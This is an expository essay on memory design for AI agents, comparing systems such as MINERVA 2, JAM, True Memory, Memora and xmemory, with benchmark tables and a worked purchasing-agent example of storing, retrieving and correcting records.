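In *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, Hintzman (1986) built the MINERVA 2 model to explore whether people need a separate store for abstract ideas. The model gives every experience its own trace, even when the experience repeats an earlier one. A trace is a list of features, each marked 1 (present), −1 (absent) or 0 (unknown). A question is represented by a probe, a list of the same length with zeros for whatever the question leaves open. The model answers in three steps.

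1. It computes the similarity between the probe P and each trace Tᵢ. N is the number of features for which either of them is not zero:

   Sᵢ = (1/N) × Σⱼ P(j) × Tᵢ(j)

2. It cubes the similarity to get the trace's activation, Aᵢ = Sᵢ³. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.512 and 0.008, so a good match counts 64 times as much as a poor one instead of four times.

3. It adds up the traces, each weighted by its activation. Hintzman calls the result the echo:

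   C(j) = Σᵢ Aᵢ × Tᵢ(j)

Suppose the purchasing agent has records of three orders.

| Order | New supplier | Late | Short delivery | Wrong invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe (1, 0, 0, 0) represents the question of what to expect from a new supplier. It matches each trace on one feature out of four, so every similarity is 1/4 and every activation is 1/64. The echo is (3, 1, 1, 1)/64. All four signs are positive, which means new suppliers tend to deliver late, send too little and get the invoice wrong, although none of the three orders had that pattern.

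If the agent removes the third order, perhaps because that supplier turned out not to be new, the echo becomes (2, 2, 0, 0)/64. This changes the generalisation without anyone rewriting a lesson. New suppliers still tend to be late, but the records no longer support any expectation about short deliveries or invoices.

A different question also produces a different generalisation. With all three orders in memory, the probe (1, 1, 0, 0) represents a question about a new supplier whose delivery is already late. The similarities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the third order doesn't affect the echo, which is (2, 2, 0, 0)/8. An agent writing a lesson beforehand would have had to anticipate both questions.

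Hintzman tested the idea on larger patterns of 13 features. Each stored example differed in four features from a prototype that the model never saw. In one run with nine examples, the model received only the name of the category, and its echo differed in sign from the prototype in one feature, so it was closer to the prototype than any stored example was. The average correlation between echo and prototype rose from 0.62 with three examples to 0.79 with nine.

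MINERVA 2 has limits that also matter for agents. The echo is a kind of average, so the conclusion about new suppliers describes an order that never happened, and a detail found in only one trace tends to disappear. Hintzman compares such a detail to one sour note in a chorus. An agent must not lose a detail such as a spending limit, so it should be able to go back to the individual records. Someone must also choose the features before storing anything, which is a form of interpretation at writing. Finally, MINERVA 2 compares the probe with every trace at once. A language model can't reread years of logs for each request, so an agent has to search first and then interpret what it finds.

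### Researching each request in the raw sessions

*Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents JAM, a system that does most of its interpretation at recall. It has a memorizer that files sessions and a researcher that investigates each request.

The memorizer saves every session in full as a file and writes a short memo about it. It uses the memos to sort related files into folders, and writes a brief guide to each folder. The researcher is a language model with three tools. It can open a folder to read its guide, search for files by keywords and embeddings, or browse a file for the answer to a specific question. It can make up to five tool calls per round, for up to 20 rounds. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes a short text that cites its sources, and another model answers from that text.

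In one example, the stored material concerns a film about a jailbreak, and the question is who warned John that evading the police would be harder than escaping. The researcher first browsed a file about John's preparations but didn't find the answer. A folder guide mentioned a meeting with a former escapee, Damon Pennington, so the researcher browsed the screenplay and found the warning there. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) contrasts this approach, in which each choice can depend on what the agent has already found, with an ordinary search, which returns a fixed set of records.

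Yan and colleagues state the aim formally. Let H be the history, q the request and c a context, meaning a text built from H for the answering model. Perf(q, c) is how well that model then performs, and |c| is the size or cost of the context:

C\*(q, H) = arg max Perf(q, c), over all contexts c that can be built from H

c\* = arg min |c|, over all contexts in C\*(q, H)

The first line selects the contexts that give the best performance, and the second picks the smallest of them. Length therefore matters only as a tiebreaker, and a context that performs even slightly better is chosen though it may be ten times as long. A business would probably weigh performance against length. The researcher's training didn't follow the formula exactly. It was first trained to imitate successful searches by a larger model, and then trained with a reward based on the share of the relevant sessions it found,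 with no penalty for length.

Yan and colleagues compared JAM with four systems that compress or organise history in advance, and with a plain search. All of them used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. NarrativeQA asks about books and film scripts. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several passages, which here were scattered through up to 224,000 tokens of text. LongMemEval scores are accuracy, and the NarrativeQA and HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the reference answer. The HotpotQA column averages the scores for three lengths of text.

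| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | NarrativeQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 26.7 | 27.4 |
| MemoryOS | 31.7 | 36.0 | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| LightMem | 33.0 | 52.4 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| A-MEM | 41.2 | 56.8 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Plain search | 43.4 | 56.2 | 32.9 | 48.2 |
| JAM, researcher untrained | 48.6 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.4 |
| JAM, researcher trained | 52.1 | 65.2 | 45.7 | 60.8 |

The trained version did best on every test. When a model judged the answers instead, it scored 79.2% on LoCoMo, against 54.7% for A-MEM, the best of the four systems that prepare memory in advance.

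The four rival systems had no comparable training, so the untrained researcher's results are a fairer test of waiting until recall. It beat all four on three of the four benchmarks. On LongMemEval, however, it did worse than both A-MEM and the plain search, so keeping the raw sessions was no advantage there until the model had learned to search them.

The training material included new dialogues from LoCoMo's generator, which may have helped on LoCoMo. But the skill carried over to questions about computer code, which the training didn't cover. Accuracy on those questions rose from 54.1% to 75.5%.

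JAM's folders and guides are derived records that the memorizer writes in advance. Yan and colleagues measured their value by giving the same trained researcher the same LoCoMo sessions as a flat collection of files.

| | Flat files | Folders with guides |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, once per history | None | 36,925 tokens, 79.5 seconds |
| Each question | 8,174 tokens, 17.1 seconds | 6,721 tokens, 13.8 seconds |
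| Word-overlap score | 49.1 | 52.1 |

The folders save about 1,450 tokens per question, which offsets the tokens used to build them after about 25 questions on the same history. The guides don't have to be especially good, since the score rose only to 52.6 when the much stronger GPT-5.5 wrote them. A poor guide can lead the researcher to the wrong folder, but the session it describes remains intact.

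### Ranking verbatim messages

True Memory, which Adler and Zehavi built at Sauron Labs, takes a simpler approach to recall. It keeps each verbatim message, with its sender and time, in a single database file that an ordinary computer can search. It also prepares summaries and speaker profiles in the background, but these don't replace the messages.

When a question arrives, a keyword search and an embedding search each produce a ranked list. The system merges them by giving each message d the score

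score(d) = Σ 1/(60 + rank of d in the list)

where the sum covers the lists in which d appears. A message that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A message that comes tenth in both scores 2/70, or about 0.029. Agreement between the two searches therefore counts for more than a top place in one of them. The system adjusts some scores, for example to favour messages from the right period, then has a reranker reorder the leading candidates. The answering model reads the top ten.

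With GPT-4.1-mini answering, True Memory scored 93.0% on LoCoMo. A plain embedding search over the original text scored 86.2%, and Mem0 scored 61.4%. Adler and Zehavi conclude that extraction is "the wrong primitive" for agent memory, but EverMemOS, which uses extraction, has the highest score in their comparison, 94.5%. They report a lead of roughly 30 points over every extraction-based competitor. This is true only without EverMemOS, which their introduction lists among the systems that parse conversations into structured records.

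The 1.5-point gap between the two leaders doesn't settle the matter. The EverMemOS team supplied its own search results for the test, and its system uses a much larger embedding model. If penfieldlabs is right about the errors in LoCoMo's reference answers, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6% under a strict judge. Both systems' scores are so close to this ceiling that the benchmark can hardly rank them.

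True Memory's elaborate ranking also helped much less on LongMemEval, where it scored 87.8%, against 87.0% for the plain embedding search, a difference of four questions in 500.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, found more evidence that a simple search can be enough. They cut the original history into pieces of 256 tokens, took the 128 pieces whose embeddings were closest to the question's, and had a reranker choose 15 for the model to read. This method beat the more complex memory systems, up to 12 of them, in six of the seven combinations of benchmark and model. Its lead was under one point on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, but about five points on MemoryAgentBench.

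Most of the early version's 357 errors came from retrieval, since the model corrected 92% of them once it had the full conversation. That is close to the 93% that GPT-4.1-mini scores on all of LoCoMo with the full text, so the failed questions were hardly more difficult than average. Of the 27 that remained wrong, Adler and Zehavi attribute about 20 to faulty reasoning. The current version does as well as reading everything, at $0.0013 per correct answer instead of $0.0129. (The paper's text calls this a fifth of the cost, but its figures give a tenth.)

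For these tests, Adler and Zehavi switched off True Memory's filter on incoming messages. The filter combines three scores: how much new information a message adds, how important its type is, and how much it differs from the most similar stored message. An exact repeat of an earlier instruction scores low on the first and third, so the filter may discard it. But if the manager repeats the Bolt instruction in June, that is good evidence that the instruction still applies. A designer who wants to defer interpretation should leave the filter off or use it only to rank messages.

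### Abstractions as an index

Some systems apply Wu and colleagues' split between key and value by searching short abstractions and giving the model fuller content to read. *MEMORA* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, from Microsoft. Each entry has a value, which contains the details, and a primary abstraction, a short phrase describing its subject. A model also writes several cue anchors, tags that provide other ways to find the same entry. The search compares a request with the abstractions and cue anchors, never with the value.

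*Memora*, Microsoft's account of its own system, gives the example of two colleagues, Dave and Sarah, who agree new dates for a prototype, a pilot and a first product. The memory entry's abstraction is that they updated the timeline of Project Orion, and its value holds all three dates. The entry also has cues such as "Dave Project Orion update" and "Project Orion pilot timeline", so a question about either Dave or the pilot can reach it. At recall, the agent can reword its query, follow shared cues to other entries, or stop.

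For the Bolt instruction, the abstraction could be "fallback supplier", with a cue for Omar's role, and the value could be the manager's full sentence.

But Memora doesn't necessarily keep that sentence. A model extracts the value from the conversation, and when a new entry seems to be about the same thing as an old one, the system merges them. Xia and colleagues also attach a record of the surrounding episode to each entry, which can be the original text or a summary. Only the original text protects the agent from a bad extraction. Even then, the abstraction and cues determine what a search can find. If neither mentions that Sarah objected to the April date, a search for objections may not find the entry.

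Memora scored 86.3% on LoCoMo and 87.4% on LongMemEval. Microsoft says it uses up to 98% fewer tokens than reading the whole history, but any selective search saves most of those tokens. The search that Bao and colleagues tested, for example, retrieved fifteen pieces of 256 tokens, about 3% of a LongMemEval-S history. With the original text, it scored 93.7% on LoCoMo and 87.5% on LongMemEval. It also processed a conversation of nearly a million tokens in 20 minutes, whereas Memora took 27 hours. So far, there is little evidence that Memora's index finds more than a good search of the text itself. Microsoft is now studying "deferred memory", which means waiting to construct a record until there is enough context to know what it should contain.

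An index is more useful when the store becomes too large to search piece by piece. *H-Mem+* (2026) models an index with several layers, from broad headings to fine detail. If 10,000 records have one heading for every ten, the first step of a search compares 1,000 headings, and another layer reduces this to 100. In the model, each added layer reduces the work of the first step by the same factor, but it also adds a level to search and increases the penalty for vaguer headings. Choosing the wrong heading near the top can hide every record beneath it, so it is sensible to search the original text directly as well.

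### Missed records

Failing to find the right records is the largest source of error in most of these tests. On MemoryAgentBench, the search by Bao and colleagues retrieved enough evidence for only 45.3% of questions, the highest rate among the systems for which they report this figure. The model answered 84.4% of those questions correctly.

Search works particularly poorly when facts depend on one another. To know which supplier the firm should use today, the agent may need the manager's instruction from March, a record of a late delivery in April and a message from Omar. These records may not contain the words "current supplier".

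Bao and colleagues tested such chains with questions in which one change alters another fact through a rule stated elsewhere. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.3% of them correctly when it received the relevant evidence in order, 48.2% when it read the whole history, and 3.7% when it relied on search. On these and other questions about tracking changes, the retrieved text contained the required values 90.5% of the time, but the full chain of reasoning that makes them current only 56.4% of the time.

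Selecting records by recency or relevance can also leave out the one the agent needs. *ContextRender* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to split a dinner bill among roommates. It looked up contact details for Kathryn, Troy and Nancy at step 8, requested payment from Kathryn and Troy at steps 15 and 16, and needed Nancy's email address at step 18. Selection by recency left out the contact list because it was old, and selection by relevance left it out because records about payments looked closer to the current step.

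Their solution is to track when values from an earlier result turn up in later steps. The agent had already used two addresses from the contact list, so the system gives the whole list higher priority. Combined with recency and relevance, this beat five other ways of shortening the history in all nine of their comparisons. It also cost 10% to 32% less than passing the full history to the model at each step. But tracking can't raise the priority of a record the agent has never used, and the first use of an old instruction may be the one that matters.

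Following links between records helps with some of these cases. In *RippleMem* (2026), accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 87.1% to 83.1% when the system could no longer go from the first records it found to related ones. Fetching more records is less reliable. Bao and colleagues found little difference between giving the model 5 passages and 60, but with 120 its score dropped by 14.6 points.

A record has likely been missed when the agent reports having no information, or acts on half of an instruction, but a direct search by name, date or order number finds what was missing. Rewording the request is a quick test. If "Can I order from Bolt?" and "What are the conditions for changing supplier?" lead to different records and different decisions, the search is at fault.

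### Readings that change between runs

A stored lesson gives the agent the same text every time, but the agent may interpret the same records differently from one reading to the next. For example, it might decide on Monday that a short delivery counts as a slip and order from Bolt, then decide on Tuesday that it doesn't count.

This problem looks small in average scores, but averages can understate it. Yan and colleagues ran the trained version of JAM three times on each benchmark, and the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 1.3 points. (On three of the four benchmarks, the score in their main comparison is the highest of the three runs, though the difference is small.) True Memory's accuracy on BEAM-1M, a set of 700 questions about conversations of a million tokens, ranged from 75.0% to 78.1%, a difference of about 22 questions. Many more answers may have changed, because an answer that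 becomes right cancels out one that becomes wrong.

Changing the model has a much greater effect. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same evidence for questions about deleted information. GPT-4o-mini answered 39% correctly, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 46% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86%. Upgrading the model can therefore improve how the agent interprets every old record without changing the store. It can also change how the agent interprets an instruction it had followed correctly for months.

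A designer can detect unstable readings by repeating the same request against an unchanged store and comparing the decisions, not the wording. If the retrieved records differ between runs, the search is unstable. If the records are the same but the decisions differ, the text is probably ambiguous or the model is unreliable. A couple of repeats is not enough. If a model reads a sentence one way nine times in ten, two independent runs will disagree only 18% of the time, and at least one disagreement will appear in five runs about 41% of the time.

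When the runs disagree about something that matters, such as whether "slips" covers short deliveries, the agent should ask the manager and store the reply as a new source record. It should also log each reading it acts on, so that an auditor can see it later.

### Invented detail

A model that reads an incomplete record may fill the gap with something plausible, as people do. *A Model of Semantic Completion in Generative Episodic Memory* (Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who remembers a water mill but paid no attention to the creek beside it. When recalling the mill, the person imagines a creek, which may look nothing like the real one, and probably doesn't notice the substitution.

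The computer model built by Fayyaz and colleagues works similarly on images of handwritten digits. It stores a compressed version of the upper part of an image, and a second network fills in the rest. When the model has stored only a little, it still produces a convincing digit, but the digit may not match the original. It can even produce one with nothing stored. Fayyaz and colleagues consider this filling in useful in human memory because it saves space and copes with missing information. In a purchasing agent, however, an invented delivery date is a fault.

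A clear answer can still be wrong. In some of Hintzman's simulations, the model had to recall a category's name from an example, and the first echo was often blurred. Feeding the echo back in as a new probe three or four times usually produced a near-perfect copy of a stored name, but sometimes it was the wrong name. When he gave the model random patterns that belonged to no category, it still classified 88% of them.

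Keeping the original text leaves fewer gaps, but a system can reintroduce them at recall. When JAM's researcher browses a file, it receives a model's summary of the relevant parts instead of the text. The researcher then writes its own account for the answering model. Either step could drop a condition such as "but check with Omar first", and the answering model might supply a condition of its own. The browsing tool would be safer if it returned the exact passage along with the summary.

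If a name, number, date or condition appears in none of the records the agent cites, that is a sign the agent invented it. A program can check names and numbers by matching text, though it will also flag legitimate calculations, such as a total. Checking conditions usually requires a second model or a person to compare the answer with the passage. Another test is to remove the cited passage and ask again. If the agent gives the same specific answer, it may not have come from memory. This test works well for private details because a model can seldom guess them. With no conversation to read, GPT-4.1-mini answered only 3.9% of LoCoMo's questions correctly.

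### Delay and cost

Unlike extraction, interpretation at recall is repeated for every request, and the user has to wait for it. JAM took 13.8 seconds per LoCoMo question, which was slower than the systems that prepare memory in advance but faster than MemAgent, a trained alternative that took 58.1 seconds. Of 56 tested versions of True Memory's search, 54 took between 1.5 and 5.4 seconds per question before the model began to answer.

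A system with slower search can still take less time overall. On ten histories with 110 questions, the search over raw text by Bao and colleagues took 2.3 seconds per question, compared with 1.1 seconds for Mem0. But it took only 50 seconds to prepare the histories, while Mem0 took 4,025. At those rates, Mem0 would have to answer more than 3,000 questions before its faster searches made up for its slower preparation. A customer service agent might answer that many, but many personal assistants never would. However, this comparison counts all seconds equally, and users notice time spent waiting for an answer much more than time spent on overnight preparation.

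The amount of computation needed at recall also depends on the question. JAM's researcher needed a median of three rounds on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and NarrativeQA, but six on HotpotQA. One in ten HotpotQA questions took 14 rounds or more, and 4.7% used all 20 without the researcher deciding that it had enough evidence. Questions that require counting across many records can need even more computation. Yan and colleagues note that the researcher's decision to stop doesn't guarantee that it has found all the evidence.

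A designer can recognise the problem by recording the time, tokens and search rounds for each request. Rising figures for the same kinds of question suggest that the store has outgrown its index. If more requests reach the limit on search rounds, the agent is probably searching for something that is missing or badly filed. The designer can also check the log for cases where the agent keeps rereading the same sessions to reach the same conclusion, which it could have saved the first time.

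## When to interpret at writing instead

Getting consistent answers may be a better reason for an agent to save a conclusion than avoiding the work of rereading. Suppose the purchasing manager asks how many of Bolt's deliveries have been late this year. An agent that searches its logs might count nine on Monday and eleven on Tuesday, depending on which records it finds and what the model treats as late. A table with one row per delivery gives the same count whenever the agent runs the same query. The count may still be wrong, but someone can check the rows.

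Petrov and colleagues at the company xmemory make the most detailed case for such tables. They accept that searching text suits questions about a topic, such as what a team has said about latency. But agents also need current values, counts, absences and joins, which link separate records (for example, which users reported errors after a certain release). A similarity search returns the passages closest to the question, but it doesn't guarantee finding every relevant one. Absence is the hardest case because to answer "Which decisions have we not revisited?", the agent must rule out a later discussion anywhere in its store.

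In their Postgres and Redis example, a model that rereads the conversation must work out each time which database the team chose, and it may wrongly pick Postgres. With a schema, the system marks each database once as active or rejected, and the agent can later list every database the firm has rejected for any purpose.

Some interpretation remains at recall, because a model has to translate the question into a formal query. If the manager asks what the team "uses", the model has to interpret that as rows marked "active". But the system can log the query, so an engineer can see exactly what the agent searched for.

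### How xmemory writes a record

Asking a model to fill in a whole record at once forces it to make many decisions together. xmemory separates them:

1. **Detect objects.** The model decides whether the text describes anything the schema covers, such as the database behind a service.
2. **Detect fields.** For each object, it decides which fields the text has evidence for.
3. **Extract values.** It fills in only those fields. If the text mentions no expiry date, for example, the prompt tells it to leave the date empty and not to estimate one.
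4. **Validate.** The system checks each stage for missing fields, wrong types, impossible values and bad formats. In one version, a second model also judges the result.
5. **Retry.** The system repeats only the part that failed and tells the model what was wrong. If it still can't get a valid value, it can ask the user or store "unknown".

The retries matter because small errors add up. If a model gets each field right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that a record of 20 fields is wholly correct is

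0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Nearly half the records would contain a mistake. Petrov and colleagues calculate that a second attempt at each failed field would raise the figure to about 98%:

(1 − 0.03²)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

This assumes that validation catches every error. If it caught only half, each field would be right about 98.5% of the time, and only 73% of records would be wholly correct. Some errors are hard to catch. For instance, the wrong Omar's staff number is still valid and will pass a format check.

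### Results on insurance claims

Petrov and colleagues tested extraction on insurance claims, comparing the results with a correct structured record for each claim. A claim contains several objects, including the policy, the incident and the insured items. The field score is F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are right (precision) with the share of correct values that the system found (recall). An object counts as correct only if every field matches, and a claim only if every object is correct. The table gives averages over ten runs.

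| Method | Fields (F1) | Objects wholly correct | Claims wholly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one pass | 96.40% | 83.56% | 42.00% |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, one pass | 96.39% | 83.98% | 44.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, one pass | 97.17% | 89.24% | 61.67% |
| xmemory, in stages | 96.97% | 86.61% | 50.00% |
| xmemory, in stages with a judge | 97.53% | 90.42% | 62.67% |

Even the best version left an error in 37% of claims. Many of those claims may be almost entirely right, since one wrong field makes the whole claim fail. The drop from 90.42% to 62.67% is about what independent errors would produce in claims with four or five objects.

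The judge clearly helped, but the choice of model mattered at least as much. Single-pass results ranged from 34% to 62% of claims, and Gemini came within a point of the full xmemory system, less than the variation between runs. These figures don't support the paper's broader conclusion that architecture matters more than model strength.

### Results on changing facts

For their main test, Petrov and colleagues invented four sets of records, on employment, education, medicine and finance, and changed them step by step. In the employment set, people get promoted and change employers, Initech renames itself Initrode, and a company dissolves. The researchers repeated the same questions after the changes. The right answer to "Which company does Alice Smith work at now?" changes three times over six updates.

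A model scored each fact in an answer separately. If the right answer is "Globex Corp and Initech" and the system answers "Globex Corp and Initrode", the model counts one correct fact, one false fact and one missing fact.

| System | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| xmemory | 97.10% | 99.15% | 95.12% |
| Mem0, without its graph | 87.24% | 89.08% | 85.48% |
| Cognee | 86.18% | 86.18% | 86.18% |
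| Mem0, with its graph | 86.07% | 88.24% | 84.00% |
| Supermemory | 80.49% | 80.49% | 80.49% |
| Zep | 80.16% | 77.44% | 83.06% |

xmemory's errors were mostly omissions. On questions about the current state of things, it stated one false fact and missed five, while Mem0 without its graph stated 12 and missed 17. For an agent that acts on its memory, a gap is usually safer than a false value, because the agent can notice it and ask.

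A second test used descriptions of shared lunches, followed by questions such as how much one person owed another. xmemory answered 95.2% correctly, and the best rival memory product, Supermemory, scored 73.75%. Consumer apps from the leading AI companies, with their own memory and tools, reached about 92%, so a purpose-built schema may not be the only way to do well. Keeping all the records did not help in one case, where a set of text files that preserved every transaction scored 12% and one that kept only the balances scored 40%.

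A company ran these tests on its own product, using data generated from the kind of structure the product stores. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks don't represent open-ended conversation. They also didn't compare the product with a plain search over the original text, so the 97.10% doesn't show how much better a schema works than verbatim storage.

### When the schema changes

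The schema in the Postgres example has no field for the reason behind a choice. If the designers add one, records of new conversations will include the reason, but the field will be blank in the old record, even though the user mentioned the high latency at the time.

Petrov and colleagues would handle this as a migration, a planned change that updates the schema, prompts and validation checks together. The system then refills old records "where possible" and marks the remaining values as unknown. Each record links to the sessions it came from, but Petrov and colleagues don't say whether xmemory keeps the text of those sessions, and they list reliable refilling as future work. The reason stays unknown unless the text was kept, in which case a model can reread it and find the latency problem.

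An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *The Backfill Problem* (2026), says designers should either accept such a loss openly or use a model to extract the new field from the old text and mark the result as less certain. It also recommends adding new fields beside the old ones, filling both for a while, and dropping the old ones only when nothing uses them. The source text should still be kept, since the next schema change may need it too.

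A designer can prevent some of these problems by storing the original values instead of conclusions drawn from them. If the delivery table has the promised and actual dates, a new query can reclassify old deliveries when the firm decides to allow a day's grace. A yes/no field for "late" alone doesn't hold enough information to do this.

### Why both sets of results can hold

The systems that lost to verbatim text in earlier tests mostly extracted facts without a schema designed for the questions. Zhou and colleagues, who compared 12 memory systems, treat free extraction and extraction into a fixed schema as different methods, and evidence against free extraction isn't necessarily evidence against using a schema. For example, when Bao and colleagues replaced the text in their search with freely extracted facts, its score on MemoryAgentBench fell from 48.3% to 28.7%. They also found that Mem0's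 accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 67.4% to 69.4% when they stopped it from updating or deleting its stored facts, so overwriting facts evidently doesn't guarantee a better record of what is currently true.

The questions also differ in how many steps they take to answer. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared searches over the raw history with six memory systems that extract or summarise it. On LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, the best raw search scored 88.9% and the best memory system 79.2%. A model given both the old and new statements, with dates, can usually pick the newer one. Finding Alice Smith's employer takes more steps, because the agent must follow two job changes and a company's new name.

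The memory systems were better at declining to answer when the history didn't contain the answer (76.7% against 70.0% on LongMemEval, and 76.2% against 61.2% on a second benchmark). They also scored higher on LongMemEval when a very small model wrote the answers. Interpreting at writing may therefore suit an agent that has to run on a weak model.

Counts and absences are hard to find by searching raw text. The benchmark *MEME* (2026) includes questions that combine facts from separate sessions, and questions where a change makes another fact uncertain and the agent should say so. On the first kind, Bao and colleagues' raw-text search scored only 19% to 21%, depending on the model, while EMem, which stores events as dated sentences, scored 36%. On the second kind, no memory system they tested scored above 20%, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 91.5% correctly when given the right evidence.

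Storing extracted facts is not enough by itself. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests answers that no single record contains. In one example, the agent must count Vera's business trips outside her home country. A cancelled hotel booking moves one trip to a city in her home country, so the count falls from three to two, though the new record covers only hotels. Until a record shows that the list of trips is complete, the correct answer is that the count is unknown.

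GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30% to 48% on such questions when it used four general-purpose memory systems. It scored 58% with a keyword search over the original text, 80% with the whole history, and 96% with only the relevant records. The memory systems updated an answer 82.4% of the time when a new record stated the new value, but only 41.1% of the time when the change followed indirectly. An agent should therefore store each trip as a row and count the rows when someone asks. If it stores the count to save time, it also needs to record which rows the count depends on, so that it recounts when any of them changes.

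*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison that the xmemory tests lack, though with documents instead of conversations. Three systems answered questions that require counting, averaging or ranking across many documents. The first used a table with a hand-written schema, and the second used a table whose schema a model had inferred from 12 documents and 10 sample questions. The third searched the original text and gave the results to a stronger reasoning model.

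| Answers judged correct | Hand-written schema | Inferred schema | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 invented hotel pages | 89.9% | 51.8% | 33.1% |
| Company financial reports | 72.5% | 23.4% | 59.8% |

The hand-written schema did best by a wide margin, but it contained every field needed to answer the questions. The inferred schema did worse than text search on the financial reports, partly because its field for capital expenditure had no specified unit, so a 1 in the table sometimes meant a million and sometimes a billion. Writing a schema by hand took only a few hours, which is worthwhile if the designer knows what people will ask.

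### Matching the stored form to the question

The table applies these results to the purchasing agent. "Rows" means records in a fixed schema, each with a date and a link to its source text.

| Kind of question | Example | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words or reasons | Why did we leave our last supplier? | Verbatim text with speaker and date |
| A general topic | What have we discussed about packaging? | Verbatim text, with summaries as an index |
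| A value that rarely changes | What is Omar's phone number? | Verbatim text with dates is usually enough |
| A value that changes often | Which supplier has the pallet contract now? | Rows that keep old values, plus the text |
| A count or total | How many Bolt deliveries were late? | One row per delivery, counted at recall |
| A join | Which buyers used a supplier that missed a date? | Rows with shared identifiers |
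| An absence | Which orders has nobody confirmed? | Rows with explicit unknowns, and a note of the period they fully cover |
| A conditional instruction | May I order from Bolt? | Rows for the condition and the required check, plus the original sentence |
| Something nobody foresaw | Which suppliers were rude to us? | Verbatim text |

In a combined design, the system stores the text and then derives rows from it. At recall, the agent can query the rows to narrow the search and read the linked passages for the details. Koshorek and colleagues tried this on the full set of questions about financial reports, using the table to select documents and a text search to find the answer within them. This combination scored 70.2%, against 67.7% for text search alone. The gain is small, but most of those questions concerned a single document, and a table helps less with such questions.

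Rows are worth the trouble mainly for questions that recur. Petrov and colleagues estimate that a text-based memory uses about three times as many tokens as xmemory when the agent reads ten times for every write, though they assumed the underlying token counts rather than measuring them. Under the same assumptions, text uses fewer tokens if the agent reads fewer than about 1.4 times per write. An found that adding extracted records to the text did not improve accuracy on ordinary conversation, so a designer should have particular questions in mind before building a schema.

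The designer doesn't have to choose every field in advance. *ScalableRAG* (2026) describes a system that adds structured fields to documents only when a question requires them. The first time someone asks for a count of short deliveries, a purchasing agent could read the old delivery messages, fill in a new field and keep it for later questions. This works only if the agent still has the messages.

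## Correcting an error in memory

Keeping the original messages also makes it possible to correct what the system derived from them. Suppose the system confused the purchasing manager's two Omars and recorded the one in finance, when the message of 3 March referred to the one in quality control. By 20 April, two summaries and a plan repeat the mistake. Correcting one record would leave the other three wrong, and the right repair depends on how the error arose.

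### Four kinds of error

| What went wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The source was wrong | The manager typed "Omar" but meant Olivia | Store the manager's correction as a new source record and mark the old statement as mistaken |
| The system misread a sound source | The manager meant Omar in quality control, and the system recorded Omar in finance | Keep the message and replace the reading |
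| The fact has changed | Omar hands the job to Priya on 1 May | Give the old record an end date and add a new one |
| The agent applied a sound record where it didn't belong | The agent asks Omar before changing the office cleaners | Keep the record, state its scope, and fix the search or the reading |

A system that always uses the newest value treats every error as a change of fact. Its records would show that Omar in finance was the right person until 20 April, although he never was. *ECHO* (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each statement two periods: when it was true and when the system held it. The corrected name is true from 3 March, although the system has held it only since 20 April.

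The distinction also matters when someone withdraws a value without giving a new one. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a client's budget that goes from $30,000 to $50,000, and then the user says the $50,000 was a mistake. To restore $30,000, the system needs a link showing which value the $50,000 replaced. The paper's system has separate operations for outdated, mistaken, withdrawn and disputed values. In 140 test cases, it restored the earlier value every time it had stored the mistaken one, but never when the experimenters made it delete replaced values. Zep's engine, Graphiti, had kept the earlier value but also never restored it, because it has no operation for reopening a closed record.

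An accurate record that is misapplied needs a different fix, because editing it to prevent one misuse can make it less useful where it does apply. ECHO filters records by whom they concern before ranking them by relevance, so that one person's preference isn't applied to another.

### Repairing the Bolt records

The table shows the store before and after the repair.

| Entry | Content | Made from | After the repair |
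|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager's message of 3 March | – | Unchanged |
| 2 | Check with Omar in finance before moving to Bolt | 1 | Kept, but marked as a misreading |
| 3 | Supplier summary: Bolt is the fallback if Omar in finance agrees | 2 | Rebuilt |
| 4 | Finance summary: Omar clears moves to Bolt | 2 | Rebuilt without this duty |
| 5 | Plan: if the Leeds supplier slips again, message Omar in finance, then order from Bolt | 3 | Rebuilt |
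| 6 | The manager's clarification of 20 April | – | New |
| 7 | Check with Omar in quality control before moving to Bolt | 1 and 6 | New |

1. Find the source record. The plan links to the supplier summary, the summary to entry 2, and entry 2 to the manager's message. The message doesn't show which Omar the manager meant, so the agent asks and stores the reply as entry 6.
2. Append the correction. Entry 7 gives the right person, the date from which this applies, and a link to the entry it replaces. Entry 2 stays in the store to explain what the agent did in March, but ordinary searches no longer return it. (A request to erase personal data needs different treatment.)
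3. Find every record that depends on entry 2, directly or through another record, and withdraw them all from use.
4. Rebuild the withdrawn records from the sources and entry 7, doing the supplier summary before the plan that relies on it.
5. Check later behaviour. Ask the agent whether it may order from Bolt and who has to agree. Also ask something that the correction should not affect, such as which supplier is the fallback.

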